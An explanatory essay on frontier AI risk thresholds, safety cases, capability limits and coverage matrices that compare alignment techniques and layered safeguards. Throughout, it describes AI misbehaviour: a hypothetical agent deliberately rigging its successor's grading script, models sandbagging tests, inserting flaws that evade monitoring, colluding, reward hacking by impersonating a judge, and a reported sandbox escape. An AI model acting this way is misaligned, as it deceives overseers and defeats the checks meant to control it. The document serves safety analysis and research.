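**Safeguards.** OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to people it trusts. It also has to stop thieves from copying the model. Harm that a misaligned model causes by itself requires other safeguards, such as close oversight of the model's actions or a system that gives it no way to carry out the harm. For each route to harm, staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set how effective they must be.

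**Residual risk.** OpenAI staff describe the remaining risk in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### How much a safeguard must stop

OpenAI doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". A company that did could work out how good its safeguards need to be. If a scenario has a yearly probability P without safeguards, the company tolerates a probability T, and the safeguards stop a share s of the cases that would otherwise end in harm, then

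P × (1 − s) ≤ T, so s ≥ 1 − T/P

For a scenario with an 8% yearly chance and a tolerance of 1%, s must be at least 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance without safeguards | Share to stop if the tolerance is 1% | Share to stop if the tolerance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 95% |
| 8% | 87.5% | 98.75% |
| 20% | 95% | 99.5% |

There are several ways to misuse this simple formula. One is to use the share of attempts that a safeguard blocks instead of the share of cases it stops. If a filter blocks 87.5% of dangerous requests and a terrorist makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%. Another is to ignore the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability, because safeguards that a company adds only after a model reaches a threshold do nothing in that case. If the chance of a miss is 10%, the safeguards have to stop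 97.2% of the remaining cases. If it is above 12.5%, even perfect safeguards leave a risk of more than 1%.

Combining safeguards makes the target easier to reach. Two safeguards that each stop 65% of cases will together stop about 88%, but only if they fail independently. Total risk can still be high when each scenario is within its tolerance, because small risks add up across scenarios.

A company's safety requirements can also depend on the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's safeguards protect people less if terrorists can get the same help from another company's model. OpenAI therefore allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than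 the competitor. That condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but two companies with the same clause could still follow each other most of the way to that company's level.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets thresholds in three "Tracked Categories":

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
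| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

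A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
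- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Scenario A meets all five criteria. Scenario B, in which criminals shut down hospital networks and 500 people die, isn't severe enough, and it may not be net new, since criminals attacked hospitals before they had capable AI. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity anyway because the criteria apply to an area of capability as a whole, and one sufficiently bad scenario is enough to include the area.

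Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria can become "Research Categories". The five categories are acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests ("sandbagging"), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for them. One of its examples of undermining safeguards is a model that embeds vulnerabilities in safeguards code. This is very close to FST-1b, in which the agent rigs its successor's test on purpose. No category covers FST-1a, in which the agent makes an honest mistake.

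*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only security controls, although it might be writing the tests for its successor. The rules for Research Categories partly fill this gap. If a model can act autonomously over long periods and reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment, but the framework lists this only as a "potential response".

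### Two laws and a second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific about method. As Touzet and colleagues note, it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. They have to write scenarios for each risk, base the risk model on them, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then compare the result with risk tiers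 that they define themselves, so each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

The two OpenAI documents differ in scope:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
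| Manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Included, but without tiers |

Under the second definition, the flawed successor test (200 deaths) counts as severe. Scenario B also does if one attack causes all 500 deaths, but not if 20 attacks kill 25 people each.

OpenAI lowered the bar from thousands of deaths to 50, but the middle and upper tiers for biology and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds of 2025 almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harms it wants to prevent, some of them should have dropped too, since killing 60 people takes less skill than killing 6,000. There might be a good reason to keep them, perhaps that the same help with a pathogen could lead to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending on luck. But OpenAI doesn't give a reason, and a reader can't tell which scenario determines the level of each tier.

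The tiers for loss of control are more informative. At the second of the three tiers, a model can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review and can exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. This is the capability that FST-1b requires. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is good practice for any framework because it gives people a list of assumptions to keep checking after release. For the flawed successor test, one such condition would be AI agents starting to write the grading scripts.

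### Whether a risk has to be measurable

"Measurable" is the hardest of OpenAI's five criteria to defend, because a danger doesn't become smaller when nobody can test for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, objects that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key risk areas. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study the risk without access to classified information, though it also cites physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

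The argument for the criterion is that staff can't act on a threshold they can't measure. Suppose a framework required extra safeguards once a model became "dangerously manipulative". Staff who wanted to release the model and staff who were worried about it would disagree over whether it qualified, and the more senior side would win. If the company fixes a test and a score beforehand, the standard is harder to change when a release is due. OpenAI can also list a risk under its Research Categories while researchers work on a test. Some harms may respond better to other measures. For influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it.

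One objection is that a company that must add expensive safeguards for measurable risks has a reason not to develop tests for other risks. Touzet and colleagues observe that analysts already tend to quantify what they can measure rather than what their scenarios show to be important. Some dangers are also hard to measure because of what makes them dangerous. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests will look safe on a test of its ability to do so.

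A risk can also become harder to measure over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that this is happening with the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it considers the category measurable. If the tests stop working as models improve, OpenAI would have to drop the category under a strict reading of its criteria, just as self-improvement became more dangerous.

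OpenAI's practice suggests a better rule. In the governance framework, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. For sandbagging, it proposes using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true capabilities. A company can apply the same principle to a risk it can't measure, by assuming that the capability is present and requiring safeguards until someone shows otherwise. Doing this for every imaginable danger would be too burdensome, but it seems reasonable for severe ones with a plausible path to harm. The company would then address those risks even if it couldn't measure them, and measurability would only affect how it did so.

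The rule had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Automated monitors began reading the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI also paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements.

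So the threshold changed what OpenAI did, before any release and without proof that the model had crossed it. But the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The announcement describes a partial pause and new controls without stating the standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether the controls were strong enough.

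### How other companies set thresholds

OpenAI's method is partly borrowed. Its five criteria draw on Meta's framework, and its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework explains most clearly how to get from a scenario to a threshold. Researchers there study the ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability it would need to play a role in that harm. They call this a critical capability level. For the flawed successor test, it would be the ability to write a flaw that a company's reviewers miss. That level also depends on the reviewers, so it would fall if they became more rushed.

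Anthropic's policy of the same year paired each capability threshold with the safeguards it required. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI later used the same reasoning for Astra.

### Safety cases

Thresholds leave a company with separate test results and safeguards, and someone still has to argue that together they make a release safe. In several British industries, companies make this argument in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case for AI as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a specific setting. The probability of a catastrophe over the deployment period has to be below an agreed level (the paper's example is 0.1%), and that level should be lower for worse outcomes.

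The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model. It then divides the system into smaller parts and argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone. Finally, it checks whether the parts could cause one together. This check matters for failures like the one in FST-1, where a script and a log are each harmless until they interact.

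Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. Applied to FST-1b, they would be:

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The agent can't write a flaw that reviewers would miss, even when engineers train it to try |
| Control | The agent could write such a flaw, but staff write all the grading scripts |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could rig a script, but it reliably chooses not to |
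| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser has judged the agent to be safe |

They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models improve. Each has a weak point. An inability argument holds only if the people looking for attacks are about as good at finding them as real attackers. A trustworthiness argument fails if the model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, and ruling this out will probably require new research. Deference raises the problem of FST-1 again, because somebody has to establish that the adviser is trustworthy, perhaps with tests that another AI agent wrote.

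Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk modelling, because they aren't designed to find every important scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. Risk models should supply the scenarios and estimates that a safety case relies on. For example, a company could write a convincing argument that its grading script is correct and its reviewers are careful. The argument would not cover the shorter route in the fault tree for FST-1, in which the script works and managers ignore the bad result.

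The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues modelled their method partly on failure mode and effects analysis. It starts from a list of threat models and allows developers to attach a probability to each claim. Clymer and colleagues also recognise the danger of omissions, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. An inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, raised a similar concern and proposed "risk cases", which direct attention to possible failures.

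Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing both a case that the system is dangerous, written by outside experts, and a case that it is safe, written by the developer. An evaluator would decide after hearing the two sides argue. The outside experts could start from the entries in a shared catalogue and ask the developer to answer each one. Touzet and colleagues are still right about the order of work, because developers who begin with the conclusion that a model is safe will tend to look for scenarios they can answer.

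### Limiting capability in general

All these methods depend on someone having thought of the scenario, but a limit on AI capability does not. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment), according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

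The measure they favour is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. The loss is the average surprise at the token that really comes next, and perplexity is another way to express it:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), perplexity = e^loss

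A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

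The advantage of a general limit over a list of thresholds is that it would slow the development of capabilities no catalogue includes, without anyone having to prove that a particular danger was measurable. But the number is hard to choose. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 that mathematical discoveries should appear there, or say at what loss a model could rig a safety test without getting caught. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a level for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which outlines a threat model with loss of control as the harm and monitoring as the safeguard.

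Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. Loss is also easy to game, for instance by leaving difficult material out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards.

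Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to exploit mistakes in how people assign them, so a limit meant to protect human control could encourage the kind of training most likely to weaken it. Loss figures also aren't comparable between companies, since each company measures loss on its own code.

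The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the newer model was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, especially for tracking one company's models over time. Pretraining has also been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

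Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer directly, because companies would put more effort into everything other than pretraining, which could shorten the delay.

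A one-year delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to improve monitoring. But a limit on loss can't replace thresholds for particular dangers, because two models with the same loss can have very different capabilities. It could supplement those thresholds by covering scenarios that nobody has written down, provided that it also accounted for training after the first stage and that outsiders could verify it.

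Other measures would track the companies' work instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The first two are directly relevant to the flawed successor test, because the scenario becomes more likely if agents are doing most of the research and people are checking less of it, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

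## Comparing alignment techniques against the same failure modes

A capability threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not which ones. Researchers can compare safeguards and techniques by checking each one against the same list of failures and recording the results in a coverage matrix, with a row for each safeguard or technique and a column for each failure. The invented matrix below covers three versions of the flawed successor test, in which the agent makes an honest mistake in the script (FST-1a), rigs the script on purpose (FST-1b), or rigs it because an employee tells it to (FST-1c).

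| Safeguard | FST-1a | FST-1b | FST-1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the agent reviews the script | ✓ | ✗ | ? |
| Staff write the script | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| A separate team runs its own test | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A ✓ means the safeguard addresses the failure, a ✗ means it doesn't, and a ? means the answer is unclear. The second copy gets a ? for FST-1c because the employee may be able to give it orders too. Each row shows one safeguard's weaknesses, and a column with few ✓s shows a failure that few safeguards address. Comparing two rows shows whether the safeguards share weaknesses.

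The ticks in the bottom row, which seem to make the other two rows unnecessary, assume that the separate team writes its own script. In the fault tree for FST-1, one route to the accident was a second test that reused the first test's script. Each cell therefore needs a written reason that other people can check.

### Two early comparisons

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, put the same four questions to every proposal:

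- **Outer alignment:** if a model really pursued the objective that developers train it on, would they like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce a model that pursues this objective and not some other one?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished system do the jobs that people want AGI for?

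The last two criteria are included because a proposal to do nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Hubinger assessed the proposals in prose rather than with ticks. One proposal is to train agents by reinforcement learning in a world that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect them with tools that reveal what a network is computing. On outer alignment, Hubinger worried that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. On inner alignment, the inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one that was trying to deceive its inspectors. The training could be expensive, and it would be hard to design a world that teaches every useful job.

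Hubinger thought earlier work had concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment. Answering the same four questions for every proposal corrects for that. The 11 proposals' chances of success are not independent, because five of them use relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training lowers that estimate. A model that could fool its overseer would weaken all five.

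Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared proposals by trying to break them. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from 2021, a "builder" suggests a way to train a model and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it would work badly. Christiano's post *My research methodology* goes through three rounds:

1. An AI predicts what cameras would show if it carried out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. This fails if the AI finds a plan that quietly gains influence and uses it to feed the cameras a pleasant fiction.
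2. AI assistants now help people to spot bad consequences. This fails if the AI's understanding of the world covers things that no camera sees, such as the code running on a computer, and nobody can split the work of reaching that understanding into pieces for the assistants.
3. Training now searches for a model of the world that people can understand. This fails if the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, with no link to the things people care about.

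The third story was inconsistent, because an AI can't simulate every atom of a world that contains its own computer. Christiano then found a more complicated version that seemed consistent. An unlikely story can still rule out a proposal, as long as it doesn't contradict what people know about the world. He gave himself a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that no such story rules out.

The second story is the most useful for comparing techniques because it applies to a whole family of them, including iterated amplification and debate. In a coverage matrix, it is a column with a ✗ in several rows. But the method can't rank the techniques it rejects. ARC was trying to get models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. A company choosing among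 imperfect techniques needs to know which ones fail in different circumstances, so that it can combine them.

### Why overlap matters

Defence in depth means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and AI developers have adopted it because each of their safeguards has flaws, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

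*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much the benefit of combining alignment techniques depends on whether they fail in different circumstances. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

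Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. For two safeguards that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if one safeguard's failure makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if the two always fail together. When each fails 10% of the time, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

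| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the risk compared with independence. At 0.5, the second safeguard is still worth having because it cuts the risk from 10% to 5.5%, but a company that assumed independence would expect 1%. The same error would affect the two safeguards in the last section that each stop 65% of cases. Together they stop 88% if they are independent, but only 76% at a correlation of 0.5, well short of the 87.5% that the example required.

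### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung, a philosopher, and Mai, a machine-learning researcher, looked for overlap among seven alignment techniques. They posted the analysis in October 2025, and the version they published in 2026 has the same table.

In **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. **RLAIF** replaces some or all of these people with an AI system that follows written principles. In **weak-to-strong training**, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In **debate**, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. **Representation engineering** finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens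 or suppresses them. **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. In **iterated amplification**, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, a model learns from the combined result, and the process repeats with the improved model.

The seven failure modes are conditions that could defeat many different techniques:

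| Short name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cost | Developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires (the "safety tax") |
| Capability | AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps |
| Deception | Early in training, models develop a strong tendency to pretend that they share people's goals |
| Collusion | AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people |
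| Emergent misalignment | Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general |
| Evaluation | Judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it |
| Generalization | A model carries the lessons of alignment training into new situations in a dangerous way |

In the matrix, a ✗ means that the condition is a failure mode of the technique, and a ✓ means that it isn't.

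| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
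| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people and there is no second AI system to collude with. The three are alike because each starts with a network already trained on a huge amount of text and then corrects it with feedback. They are also the cheap techniques, so a company that combines the techniques it can afford will tend to combine ones with the same weaknesses.

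Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate gets a ✓ for deception, while representation engineering gets a ✗. Representation engineering covers capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and evaluation. Dung and Mai conclude that the combination deserves much more research if the two prove compatible. They also recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as everything else. For Scientist AI, they suggest publicly funded projects, which could continue even if they fell behind commercial competitors.

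The cost column needs a different rule from the others. One technique that withstands deception may be enough to protect the whole stack from it, but adding a low-cost technique doesn't reduce the cost of a high-cost one. Setting cost aside, two pairs in the table cover every column: Scientist AI with representation engineering, and Scientist AI with iterated amplification.

### Checking the cells

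Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some cells in their table don't match the reasons they give in the text. The table doesn't count deception or collusion as failure modes for iterated amplification, but they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Scientist AI has a ? for capability, but they call capability a failure mode in the text. Representation engineering has a ✓ for cost, but they describe its cost as moderate.

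The text gives reasons and the table doesn't, so the text is probably the better guide. Following it changes the count:

| Technique | Published ✗ | Published ? | Corrected ✗ | Corrected ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| RLHF | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Debate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| RLAIF | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
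| Weak-to-strong | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Dung and Mai identify Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes. After the corrections, representation engineering ties with Scientist AI for the fewest, and iterated amplification is closer to RLHF than to either of them. Even if "may be prone" is marked only as a ?, iterated amplification has two crosses and two question marks and still ranks third.

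The discussion also describes representation engineering as prone to deception but not to the other weaknesses of debate. It leaves out generalization, although the table has a ✗ there and the text calls it a key failure mode. Training a model on its internal representations may teach it to deceive more effectively. Debate has a ✗ for generalization too, so the pair has a shared failure mode. (The discussion omits debate's ✗ for capability as well, but representation engineering covers that one.)

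Debate's ✓ for deception is a harder problem. Dung and Mai argue that debate can expose a deceptive model "if successful", citing a mathematical proof that honest strategies win under idealized assumptions. They also say that good enough feedback may prevent deception in weak-to-strong training, yet they give that technique a ✗. By the same standard, debate should get a ? at best, in which case neither technique in the pair reliably deals with deception.

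Two conditions can also occur together. Debate fails if the debaters collude, and representation engineering fails if the model is deceptive. These two crosses are in different columns of the matrix, so using both techniques looks safe against either condition alone. But two copies of a deceptive model may well share a hidden goal, which gives them a reason to collude, and then both techniques fail at once. The matrix misses this because the analyst considers one condition at a time, as in failure mode and effects analysis.

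### New evidence on debate

Dung and Mai knew of no case in which anyone had used debate to train a highly capable model, which is partly why they marked its cost "?". Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since done so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the RLAIF version, the judge decided whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution, and was rewarded when the judge rejected that solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

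Under RLAIF, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with RLAIF, and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Debate's peak was only slightly higher than RLAIF's, but its accuracy stayed near that peak. That matters more because, on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

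The experiment supports RLAIF's ✗ for capability, because the feedback became less reliable as the model became more capable than its judge. It also shows that developers can add debate to a model after ordinary training, a possibility Dung and Mai had left open. Debate's cost is still a ?, since it needed more training steps.

The evidence on deception is weak. When the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, but they describe this as a mild test and leave learned misalignment for later work. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and with a weakened judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

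### What a count of crosses leaves out

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing. A 2% chance of failure can therefore produce the same ✗ as a 90% chance. The table also doesn't show how likely the condition is to arise.

Suppose technique X has five crosses, for conditions that each have a 2% chance of arising, and technique Y has two, for conditions that each have a 30% chance. If every condition defeats the technique half the time and the conditions are independent, X fails about 5% of the time and Y about 28%, so Y is more than five times as likely to fail despite having fewer crosses. Differences in severity could widen or reverse the gap. If careless fine-tuning makes a chatbot generally hostile, its owner may notice within a day, while a model that deceives its developers until they can no longer stop it could cause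 a catastrophe.

Some crosses also represent the same danger twice. For RLHF, the deception column covers models that pretend to be aligned during training and then misbehave in use. The example under generalization is a model that learns to be honest in training, or to pretend to be, but is dishonest elsewhere. Merging the two columns would remove one ✗ from RLHF but none from debate, which has a ✗ for generalization but not for deception.

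A shared failure mode isn't a measured correlation either. Take two techniques that both have a ✗ for deception and that each fail 10% of the time overall. Suppose that, once it is known whether the model is deceptive, one technique's failure makes the other's no more likely. How often they fail together then depends on how much deception raises the chance of failure:

| Chance of a deceptive model | Each technique fails if it is deceptive | Each fails if it isn't | Both fail | Correlation |
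|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 9% | 1.04% | about 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 12.5% | 80% | 0% | 8% | 0.78 |

All three cases would look the same in the matrix, although the risk of a joint failure differs by a factor of eight. The matrix is a good way to find pairs of techniques that might fail together, but measuring how often they do requires an experiment.

### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

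The basic experiment is to give two safeguards the same cases, record which cases each misses, and compare the number both miss with the number expected if their misses were independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 actions.

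| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss if independent | Both really missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' figures imply a correlation of about 0.43, while the rules and the judge were close to independent, although the rules were less accurate. Yang also compared ways of strengthening a stack of three judges. Across the four possible stacks, adding the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, and adding the remaining judge caught 22. These figures count an action referred to a human as a miss. Counting it as a catch changes them to 31 and 21. Adding more rules to the rule set cut its own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the three-judge stacks had missed. A company that tests each safeguard alone could therefore spend money on an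 improvement that doesn't help the combined system.

AI judges may increasingly make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research that found substantial common failures among 48 programs AI coding agents had written to the same specification. It also describes other work that found models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, it will weaken every technique in which one AI system checks another.

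But a high correlation can overstate shared weaknesses, because some cases are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against people trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot, simulating the attackers with software that adapted to each safeguard. For the 15 pairs that didn't include a guard model (a separate AI system that screens requests and answers), the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on a chatbot with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Allowing for this removed 71% of the association between the safeguards. Hard cases also account for between 32% and 62% of the tendency of Yang's judges to fail together.

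Alotaibi and Ahmed also separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different attack on each?
- Do both safeguards fail on exactly the same input?
- How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

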